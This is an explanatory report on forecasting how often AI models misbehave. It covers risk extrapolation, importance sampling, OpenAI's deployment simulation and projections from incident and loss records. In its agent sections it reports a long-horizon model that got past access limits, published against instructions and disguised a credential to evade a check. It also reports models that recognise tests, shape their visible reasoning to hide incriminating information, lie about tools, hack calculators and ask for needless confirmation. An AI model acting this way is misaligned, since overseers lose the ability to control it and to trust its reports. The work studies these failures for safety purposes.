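The average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50, but 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth. The other 28% must therefore have been wrong by more than three orders of magnitude on average. When the test had 900 queries and the deployment 90,000, 86% of forecasts were within a factor of ten. A developer with one test set would not know whether its forecast was close or far off.

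Increasing the test from 100 to 1,000 queries reduced the average error in predicted worst-query risk by about 0.7 orders of magnitude, compared with about 0.1 for the baseline.

For safety, the direction of the error matters as much as its size. The straight-line method underestimated the worst-query risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so the straight-line method tends to overestimate the risk. Jones and colleagues found that these overestimates grew as the forecasts extended further.

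The aggregate-risk forecasts extend to 500,000 queries, but each topic had only 100,000. For larger deployments, the experimenters drew the same queries repeatedly, so these results don't test what rarer queries would do.

Most of the experiments also defined the elicitation probability as the chance of one fixed sentence containing the information, which takes a single pass through the model to calculate. A model can convey the same information in many other words, so this is narrower than the chance of a dangerous answer. In a smaller check on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the experimenters drew at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained a telltale keyword. Forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5, while assuming that deployment would be no worse than the test gave an error of 0.47, a factor of three. This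 supports the method, but only for failures common enough to appear in a few hundred answers.

The forecasts also helped somewhat in deciding how to search for attacks on a fixed budget, where the choice was between running many queries on a cheap model and fewer on a better one. Choosing by forecast was right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. When the true risks differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time.

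### Misaligned choices

A model can behave badly even when users don't attack it. Jones and colleagues also studied system prompts, the standing instructions a company uses to adapt a model to a job such as sales or medical advice. They generated 100,000 system prompts and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions under each. One option in every question was a misaligned action, such as gaining power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The elicitation probability was the chance that the model chose that option.

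The forecasts of worst-query risk were off by 5 percentage points on average, against 12 for the simpler baseline method. The gap was smaller, 14 points against 18, in the cases where a developer would most want a forecast because no system prompt in the test had pushed the probability above 50%. When the experimenters averaged over sets of ten questions, the two methods did about equally well.

The experiment used only 107 questions, all synthetic. As the paper acknowledges, a model's choice between two given options might not reflect what it does when it isn't given any. The experiment supports the claim that the extrapolation works for ordinary use as well as for attacks, but it is much weaker evidence about how often a model would actually resist a shutdown.

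### Where the line goes wrong

Forecasts did worse in a later test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) measured the chance that each of eleven open models would begin its reply with an offensive word. The prompts were real ones labeled as toxic in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. With 44 test prompts, the typical forecast was too low for every model at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was furthest below the true worst-query risk, that risk was between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

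Forty-four prompts is a harsh test because the ten highest scores make up almost a quarter of the sample, too large a share to count as extreme. Picking each model's worst size also makes the numbers look worse. When Schwarzer and Niekum used 5,000 test prompts to forecast a deployment of 50,000, the forecasts were too high on average for four of the five scores they tried, which included reply length and toxicity. The size and even the direction of the error seem to depend on the behaviour and the test.

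Their analysis traces the error to several sources. One is chance, which affects the highest test scores. The method treats the highest of 1,000 scores as about a one-in-1,000 event, but on a logarithmic scale its average rarity is closer to one in 1,800. This tilts the line upwards and makes forecasts too high, which may explain much of the tendency towards false alarms. Another source is curvature, because the true scores may not follow a straight line beyond the test. If they climb faster than the line, the forecast is too low, and if they level off, it is too high.

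The most worrying source of error is a rare kind of query that the test happens to lack. Suppose that one query in 10,000 uses a trick that nearly always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of these, so a line fitted to the test results would describe only the other queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries would contain about ten. A forecaster who saw only the ordinary queries could predict these failures only if scores on those queries carried some information about the trick.

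Schwarzer and Niekum therefore propose training the model until its worst failures fall where the line predicts. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, their first attempts left the models unable to give usable replies. A gentler version cut the error by a factor of about three and left ordinary answers intact. They acknowledge that training a model against its own risk measure may improve the score without making the model safer.

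### Estimating the chance of a rare answer

The straight-line method needs an elicitation probability for each test query, and measuring a small probability by repeated sampling is slow. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries on average, 500 tries have only about a 5% chance of producing one.

*Importance sampling* is an old statistical method for this problem. The tester draws answers from a substitute model that produces the rare behaviour more often. To correct for the substitution, the tester weights each answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the substitute. Suppose 250 of 500 answers from the substitute are harmful, and each of those 250 is 5,000 times less likely under the original. The estimated probability of a harmful answer from the original is then 250 × (1/5,000) ÷ 500, or one in 10,000. The method is right on average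 if the substitute can produce every harmful answer that the original can. If the substitute rarely produces some of them, a single estimate can be badly wrong.

Angell and colleagues applied this method to the five small models in their study, using deliberately unsafe versions as substitutes. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for invented facts (hallucination) and excessive agreement with the user, though they tried only 20 queries for each. It requires access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed commercial model.

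Because the estimates took less computation, it became practical to compare many versions of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to defeat the safeguards. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 under the most dangerous rewording. The lower figure is somewhat doubtful, since the brute-force check used only 10,000 answers and could not have confirmed a probability that small. The larger pattern held in a direct check on 100 requests. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each version 100 times, 11% of the original requests produced at least one harmful answer, compared with 61% of the most dangerous rewordings.

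The paper also claims to predict the risk from unseen queries. It used 30% of the 7,725 rewordings as a test set to predict the risk from the rest. A random split like this puts wordings of virtually every request in both groups, so the unseen queries were mostly new wordings of requests already in the test set. The prediction also used the test probabilities without extrapolating the tail of their distribution, so it could not have predicted a query worse than any in the test set.

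Other methods keep the original model but change which attempts get the most testing. *Splitting* breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event might become six successive steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. At each step, the tester drops the attempts that fail and copies those that succeed. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to partly written answers, drawing more samples from those that look likely to end in the rare behaviour.

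These estimators can miss a rare risk entirely. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied events with odds between one in 100,000 and one in a billion in very small models. Methods that searched for triggering inputs often found none and returned an estimate of exactly zero. The best method depended on how heavily each kind of mistake was penalized. One that tended to overestimate did better when underestimates carried a heavy penalty, and a less biased one generally did better when both mistakes were penalized about equally. By that reasoning, the straight-line method's tendency towards false alarms could help a developer deciding whether to release a dangerous model, but hinder one deciding which of 50 minor faults to fix.

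### Tests on agents

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, for example by running code or managing files. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that with a billion users running agents continuously, even a one-in-a-billion failure could happen many times. However, its experiments cover language model outputs rather than the results of agents' work.

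Schwarzer and Niekum tested the straight-line method on an agent, which they believe was its first use outside language models. The agent was a small neural network that crossed a grid to reach a goal, and its score measured how far it fell short of the best possible result. Most layouts had no traps, but about 0.15% had many. A test of 96 layouts usually contained none of the layouts with traps, while a deployment of 1,920 contained about three, so the experiment was designed to make the forecast too low. Their training method cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about as much as training the agent to perform better did.

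The experiment shows that the calculation can be applied to whole tasks as well as to single answers, but it provides little evidence about coding agents that work for hours, where a small early mistake can change every later step. Running enough tests is also difficult. Measuring 1,000 tasks with 100 runs each, at ten minutes a run, would take nearly 17,000 hours of agent time and would still miss most failures rarer than one in 100 runs. Angell and colleagues suggest extending importance sampling to long conversations by simulating the user's replies, but their experiments used single questions and models that do not reason at length before answering.

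### Attackers, new uses and actual damage

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the test and deployment queries came from the same source, and no attacker learned from a refusal. Real attackers reword their requests and share what works. Even a mild form of adaptation, choosing the best of 25 wordings, raised the share of successful requests to Llama-3.1-8B from 11% to 61%. Once somebody publishes a reliable trick, many queries become dangerous at once, and the line that the developer fitted a week earlier no longer describes the current mix of queries.

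Ordinary use also changes as people find new tasks for a model. Jones and colleagues hope that past queries will often represent future ones, and suggest refitting the line during deployment as new queries arrive. Refitting would help with gradual change, but Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount in their worst cases. For example, if two queries in a billion came from a new attack that always worked, an ordinary comparison with the test queries would not reveal the difference, but a billion-query deployment would contain two such failures on average.

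How far a forecast extrapolates also matters. The longest forecasts of worst-query risk went from 100 queries to 90,000, just under three powers of ten. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion would span six. The paper describes forecasts on that scale as needing "only slightly more extrapolation" on a logarithmic plot, which seems too optimistic because a small change in slope altered the invented example so much.

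Even a perfect forecast of the number of bad answers is not enough to predict how much harm they will cause. In that example, a billion queries were expected to produce 1,500 failures. If one recipient in 1,000 used the answer to cause $1 million of damage that they could not otherwise have caused, the expected loss would be $1.5 million. If one in a million did, it would be $1,500. Testing more queries would not show which estimate was closer, because the loss depends on who is asking and what they can do with the reply.

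## Simulating a release and checking the prediction afterwards

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, can test a new model on realistic queries because it has records of real conversations. Williams and colleagues, who work there, replay conversations that people had with an earlier model and have the new model write the next reply. They call this *deployment simulation*, and it has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, and cut off each conversation after the chosen message.
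2. Have the candidate model, the one awaiting release, write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. Fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour, count how often it occurs in the new replies, and freeze those rates as the forecast.
5. After release, grade real conversations with the new model in the same way and compare the rates.

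For example, if 20 of 100,000 simulated replies misreport what a tool did, the forecast is that 20 in 100,000 real replies will too. The simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have reacted. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

### The GPT-5 releases

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. The conversations covered the releases of the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, using GPT-5 as the grader. Eleven categories were disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or claiming to have finished a task.

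The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

The team compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's older test set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For the other, the team assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it was with the previous model.

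### Predicting the direction of change

When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 comparable cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for the older test set. Over all 20 categories, including those the older set doesn't cover, it was right on 84% of such changes.

Three of the older set's six mistakes concerned extremism. No model had given an extremist reply in the older set, so it predicted no change each time. Without those three cases, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the older set 7. With smaller changes included, the simulation scored 20 out of 27 and the older set 16. The simulation probably predicts direction better, but its lead is less secure than it looks from the headline percentages.

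### Predicting the rates themselves

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and actual rates on a logarithmic scale across 60 forecasts, with a median error of a factor of 1.5. Much of the correlation exists because common kinds of misbehaviour tend to stay common. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and about 0.87 for a forecast of no change.

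The simulation also showed no significant improvement over the previous model's rate in the registered statistical test. The *p*-value was 0.66, and a value below 0.05 would conventionally count as evidence of an improvement. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change.

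The simulation did better against the older test set, coming closer in 6 of 9 categories (*p* = 0.047). Williams and colleagues don't treat this result as confirmation, because they had corrected two errors in the analysis after seeing the outcomes. Both corrections made the simulation look worse, which is some reason to trust their account.

The table shows eight of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

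| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Inventing facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
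| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Overall, the simulation did about as well as assuming no change, but that average combines large successes with large failures. The simulation correctly predicted that lying about tools would triple. It also predicted that invented facts would fall by half, but they became more common. It predicted a slight fall in replies that encourage an unhealthy dependence on the chatbot, but these became about 2.5 times as common.

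### Where the errors came from

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. The cruder method, which uses the previous model's rates as forecasts, had a smaller worst error for GPT-5.4, not much more than a factor of five.

To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Users' requests were then the same in the simulation and in reality, so any difference in the rates had to come from the simulation. To isolate the effect of changes in what people asked, they compared GPT-5.4's replies to these conversations with its replies to the older GPT-5.2 conversations.

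The largest errors came from the simulation. If it had reproduced ChatGPT perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects that the simulation was off mainly because its software for generating replies differed from ChatGPT's, a difference the team has since fixed.

This is encouraging, since a developer can fix its own software more easily than it can predict what people will ask next. But the four models were all chatbots released within about seven months. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show how well the method would work if a new model could do a different kind of work. Rates also drifted from week to week while the model stayed the same, and the typical drift was larger than the typical change between successive models. Updates to ChatGPT's standing instructions may explain some of this drift. The team now thinks that replaying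 only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

The search for new misbehaviour had one success, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team ran the search retrospectively and found that the simulated replies would have revealed the problem before release. This is weak evidence that the search would find other misbehaviour, because it is a single case and the behaviour was fairly common. For GPT-5.4, the team found nothing new in about 700,000 real conversations. Assuming the search detects anything that appears at least ten times, the team concluded that no new kind of misbehaviour occurred more than about 3 times per 100,000 replies.

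### Later forecasts

OpenAI has kept using the method. Its April 2026 safety report for GPT-5.5, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), called the simulation experimental and said its estimates sometimes had significant biases. By June, replaying GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5 gave a median error of only 1.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). OpenAI then forecast that with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, disallowed sexual content would rise by about 40% and disallowed replies about mental health would fall by about 40%. For this forecast, it compared two simulations, rather than a simulation and real use, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel out.

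However, OpenAI did not score its GPT-5.5 forecasts, because it had changed the simulation so much since April that it considered a fair comparison infeasible. Improving the method is sensible, but a forecaster also has to keep taking the old measurements long enough to check the old forecasts and build a track record.

### Models that recognise a test

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a risk forecast based on that test will be too low. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations.

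Replaying real conversations removes many of the clues that a model is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked it to sort them into tests and real use. It classified 98.9% to 100% of the records from conventional tests as tests, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions. It classified only 5.4% of real conversations as tests and, OpenAI reports, 5.1% of simulated ones.

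The team also searched the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These appeared in 0.018% of real conversations and in 1.2% to 26.8% of conventional alignment tests. On this and the other measures, the simulated rate was within a factor of 2.6 of the real one. This similarity is probably the method's clearest advantage over conventional tests, and it holds even where the forecasts are poor.

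### Agents with simulated tools

Replaying an agent's work is harder because the agent reads files, runs programs and sends requests to other computers, all of which may have changed since the original run. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage being forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model imitate the tools. They gave it the record of the original task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. They tried this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A third model saw the real and simulated versions of each task and had to pick the real one. When the second model had none of the four aids, the third model mistook the simulation for the real version 11.6% of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it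 had guessed.

When GPT-5.4 repeated its own earlier tasks in simulation, it misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories, nearly always in minor ways. The paper gives no later measurement to check this prediction.

OpenAI used the method again for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each repeated 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. It flagged 34 of Astra's attempts and 73 of Sol's, but it flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials.

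The simulation seems to have been less convincing this time. The judging model mistook Astra's simulated work for real work 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original work. OpenAI cautions that several models produced the original work, so the 0.76% figure isn't a clean baseline.

How much this matters depends on which tasks made Astra suspicious. If they were a random 9.6% of the tasks and Astra behaved perfectly on all of them, the true number of serious cases would be about 38 instead of 34. If Astra was suspicious mainly of tasks where it would otherwise have misbehaved, the error could be many times larger. OpenAI repeated the comparison without the tasks where either model had mentioned a test, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

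That check is reassuring only if the models' suspicions appear in their written reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra was better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. In separate tests by the evaluation group Apollo Research, Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting. Because of this and the short time it had for testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

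### Failures spread over many steps

Some failures appear only when an agent works for hours. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model misbehaved in ways that the company's existing tests had not captured, and OpenAI paused access.

Earlier models usually stopped when they met a restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case it spent about an hour finding a way past the limits on outside access, then published its results despite instructions to post them only on an internal channel. In another it disguised a credential to get it past an automated check. OpenAI points out that each step in a sequence can look acceptable even when the overall outcome would not be. A grader that scores each action separately could therefore record no failures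 in a task that ended in a breach.

Replayed conversations are a poor source of such cases. If the old model gave up at a restriction, the record doesn't show what a more persistent model would do next. The version for coding agents is better in this respect because it regenerates the agent's whole last turn, which can include hundreds of actions. But the tasks still come from people who were working with a less persistent model, and those people may well give its successor longer and more open-ended tasks.

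OpenAI responded by turning the failures into new tests, training the model to remember its instructions over long tasks, and adding a monitor that reviews all of the model's work on a task and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour. OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor and restored limited access.

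These are reasonable precautions, but tests built from known failures can't estimate how often unknown ones will occur. In this case, OpenAI learned about the problem by letting a few people use the model under supervision. For long tasks, a small monitored release may give better forecasts than any simulation built on older models, although it exposes its users to the risk being measured.

### A version with public conversations

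Outsiders can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried replaying 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024. Predictions from these conversations were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. They correctly identified which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

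A companion study, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), covered five models and 19 categories. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. WildChat messages prompted calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate, although people wrote them before the behaviour existed. In the six categories closest to agents' work, such as misreporting finished tasks, errors were about 37 times as large as in the others. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

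Outside researchers usually can't see a model's full reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misaligned behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

They also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Because the judge might favour models from its own maker, they repeated the comparison with o3 as the judge, and the ranking barely changed. But o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from a different company would have been a better check.

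### What the rates leave out

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the grading instructions, ran the simulation and measured the outcomes. It registered its GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly, which made them hard to change later, but nobody outside the company can check the real rates. It also used the same grader before and after release, so if the grader misses some kind of misbehaviour, it will miss it both times and the forecast will still look accurate.

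A test of the monitor for coding agents shows how this could happen. OpenAI ran the monitor on serious cases after removing the description of the relevant category from its instructions. The monitor still gave 95% of the cases at least the second-highest severity level then used for real cases, but it gave fewer than half of them the level that staff mainly review.

The main forecasts also cover only part of ChatGPT's use. They exclude business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attachments and people who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They also exclude the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models, so fraud automated through the API would not appear in either the forecast or the outcome.

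The method also misses rare failures. In OpenAI's experiments, it could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, much as in importance sampling, but this would not reveal dangers that no old conversation could prompt.

The forecasts don't reach far ahead either. The outcomes for GPT-5.4 came from the second and third weeks after its release. GPT-5 had three successors in the study within about seven months, so a forecast for a whole year would have to account for models and conversations that don't exist yet.

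The rates also don't measure how much harm each kind of misbehaviour does. Calculator hacking usually wastes a little computing time, while encouraging emotional reliance might leave someone isolated, yet the two were about equally common with GPT-5.4, at 35 and 32 per 100,000 replies.

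## What records of incidents and losses can be projected forward

Records of past incidents and losses come closer to measuring damage than simulated replies do, and a forecaster can project them forward if collection methods stay reasonably constant.

### The main records

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit archive that opened in November 2020, defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If a bank employee stops someone from sending money to a scammer who has cloned a relative's voice, that counts as a near harm. If a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, that usually doesn't count, because the safeguard worked. Editors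 record allegations without ruling on whether they are true.

The database gained 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025), a chapter of its annual AI Index. The next edition, *Responsible AI* (2026), reports 362 for 2025, up another 55%.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a second record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. It defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI leads directly or indirectly to harm, such as injury, property damage or a human rights breach. Software collects cases from news reports in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. A year at that average would bring about 3,900 incidents, nearly eleven times the AI Incident Database's total for 2025. Much of the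 gap must come from differences in how the two records collect and define incidents. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on a definition as of July 2025.

The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, counts 1,008,597 complaints and $20.877 billion in losses, mostly from fraud such as fake investments. Staff label a complaint "AI related" if it contains any reference to AI. In 2025 they applied that label to 22,364 complaints with $893 million in losses, about 4% of all losses.

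### From a count to a forecast

Turning such a count into a forecast takes a measure of exposure. Dividing past incidents by past exposure gives a rate. The forecaster then makes one assumption about how the rate will change and another about how use will grow:

expected incidents in a year = exposure that year × incidents per unit of exposure

Multiplying by the average loss per incident gives the expected loss, and adding up the years gives the cumulative loss.

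When use grows, the rate of incidents can fall much faster than their number. According to the AI Incident Database, air travel deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. If total passenger miles had grown tenfold over that period, the number of deaths would have fallen only about eightfold.

The average loss can matter more than the number of incidents. The FBI received 27% more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, but reported losses grew about fivefold, because the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. A forecaster who correctly predicted the number of complaints but assumed a constant average loss would have missed most of the increase in losses.

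Incident databases rarely include a loss figure to multiply the number of incidents by. One entry might describe an offensive chatbot reply and another a fatal crash. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* adds a severity score from 1, for negligible harm, to 5, for catastrophic harm, which helps separate the serious cases. But a score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a score of 2, so adding the scores doesn't give the total harm.

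### A projection of cybercrime losses

The FBI's loss series is long enough for a simple extrapolation. Reported losses rose from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.877 billion in 2025, a factor of 2.03 in three years, or about 27% a year. If they grew at the same pace for two more three-year periods, losses in 2031 would be 20.877 × 2.03 × 2.03, or about $86 billion. This figure only extends the past growth rate and is not an FBI forecast. It also exceeds the median expert forecast in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), even with rapid AI progress.

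The table shows how much the answer depends on which past growth the forecaster extends.

| What continues after 2025 | Losses in 2031 | Total for 2026–2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Average growth since 2020, 38% a year | $143 billion | $445 billion |
| Average growth since 2022, 27% a year | $86 billion | $309 billion |
| Growth in the last year, 26% | $83 billion | $301 billion |
| Average dollar increase since 2022, $3.5 billion a year | $42 billion | $199 billion |

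All four rows use the same official series. For comparison, reported losses from 2020 to 2025 came to about $71 billion. CyberScoop, a news site, calls this a five-year total, but the losses add up to that amount only if all six years are included.

Growth rates rarely last. Losses in this series grew by about 57% a year from 2020 to 2022, then more slowly. A forecaster who extended the 57% rate in 2022 would have predicted nearly $40 billion for 2025, almost twice what the FBI reported. That forecast would have covered only three years, while the projection to 2031 covers six.

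The projection is also a poor estimate of harm from AI, because the series covers all cyber-enabled crime. Even if no crime in 2022 had involved AI, the losses labelled as AI related in 2025 would account for only about 8% of the increase since then. The label probably misses some cases, since a victim who never suspects that a voice was fake won't mention AI. It may also include cases where the victim guessed wrong. Investment scams cost victims more than $8 billion in all, but complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of that. The FBI takes this gap as a sign that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved, but it could also exist because most of the scammers did not use AI.

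The FBI didn't use the label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no trend to extend. Its figures also provide no baseline to subtract.

Recorded complaints and losses can also rise because reporting changes. Among people aged 60 and over, complaints of phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money) rose from 2,856 in 2023 to 48,064 in 2025. A seventeenfold increase in two years suggests that how people report phishing, or how the FBI sorts complaints, changed along with the crime. Each complaint can have only one crime type, so a change in sorting could move thousands of complaints from one type to another. If victims went from reporting 10% of all losses to reporting 13%, the recorded total would grow by 30% with no increase in crime.

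Some losses are mostly missing from the records. The FBI reports only $32 million in losses from ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays. It warns that this figure usually excludes lost business, wages and repairs, and that some victims report no amount. Agencies' totals for the same kind of fraud also differ. The Federal Trade Commission's figure for investment-scam losses in 2025 was $7.9 billion, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people, while the FBI's was $8.6 billion.

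### Choosing what to divide by

The AI Incident Database's count has a similar problem, and dividing it by use, the obvious remedy, gives a rate that rises or falls depending on how use is measured. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said ChatGPT had 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and 800 million in October 2025. Dividing each year's incidents by these figures gives 0.78 incidents per million weekly users for 2024 and 0.45 for 2025, a fall of 42%, although the count rose by 55%.

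The number of firms using AI has grown more slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18% to 22% in eight months, on the same Census question, or about 35% a year. If adoption had grown at that rate between 2024 and 2025, incidents per adopting firm would have risen by about 15%.

The choice would not affect the forecast if both trends continued. Incidents grow by 55% whether use grows by 167% and the rate falls by 42%, or use grows by 35% and the rate rises by 15%. The forecasts differ when the forecaster expects growth in use to change. ChatGPT's growth must change, because at that first pace it would need more users than there are people within three years. The last column assumes that use grows by only 20% a year from now on, while the rate keeps changing as before.

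| Measure of use | Growth in use | Change in incidents per unit of use | Forecast change in yearly incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users | +167% | −42% | −30% |
| American firms using AI | +35% | +15% | +38% |

Neither measure is a good denominator for the count, because the database includes crashes of partly automated cars and wrongful arrests after faulty face recognition, which have nothing to do with ChatGPT. It would be better to divide the crashes by miles driven with the system switched on, and the arrests by the number of face searches police run.

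The share of firms that have adopted AI also stops rising long before their use of it does. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reports, citing the 2026 AI Index, that 88% of surveyed firms have adopted AI, so that share can grow by at most about 14% before it reaches 100%. Use can keep growing after that, because a firm that tried a chatbot once and a firm that runs a thousand agents all day each count as one adopter. Adoption figures also depend heavily on which firms are surveyed and what counts as using AI, as the gap between 88% and the Census figure of 22% shows.

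A survey that asks each organisation about its own incidents avoids some of this, since the same people supply both the count and the denominator. Shadow AI Watch, a secondary source that needs checking against the original survey, reports that 8% of organisations reported an incident in both 2024 and 2025, but that the share of those with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. If these figures are right, the problem was growing within affected organisations rather than spreading to new ones, which neither database's total would show.

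An incident rate can be meaningless if its denominator is badly matched to the incidents. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) combines incidents from AIAAIC, another public archive, with new AI products listed on a website. The first 18 months of data contain 346 incidents and 9,688 products, and the next 20 months contain 1,688 incidents and 755 products. Dividing incidents by products would suggest that incidents per new product rose about 60-fold. *RiskLens* does not make this claim, and the fall in listed products surely reflects how the data were gathered.

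One tool ranks past incidents by their relevance to a new product. A language model rated its choices above a simpler method's in 85% of comparisons for products from the later period. The tool could help a company notice a danger it had overlooked, but finding a relevant incident doesn't show how often the same thing will happen again.

### When the editors change the count

People decide what enters these records, and their rules change. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes guidelines that the editors developed over years as new technologies and kinds of harm appeared. Under the 1 October 2026 version of the guidelines, a whole campaign and the separate incidents within it may each have an entry when both are useful. A wave of fake celebrity videos could therefore add one entry or a dozen. Anyone comparing the number of entries in 2027 with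 the number in 2025 will need to check how editors applied the rule.

The number of entries also depends on what journalists report and how much time editors have. Stanford HAI says manual review produces better records but slows additions, and that coverage favours English-language media and highly visible incidents. If growth of 55% a year continued, the editors would have to add about 5,100 incidents in 2031, or 14 a day. They might fall behind, and the count would then level off even if harm kept growing.

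### Whether more capable models do more harm

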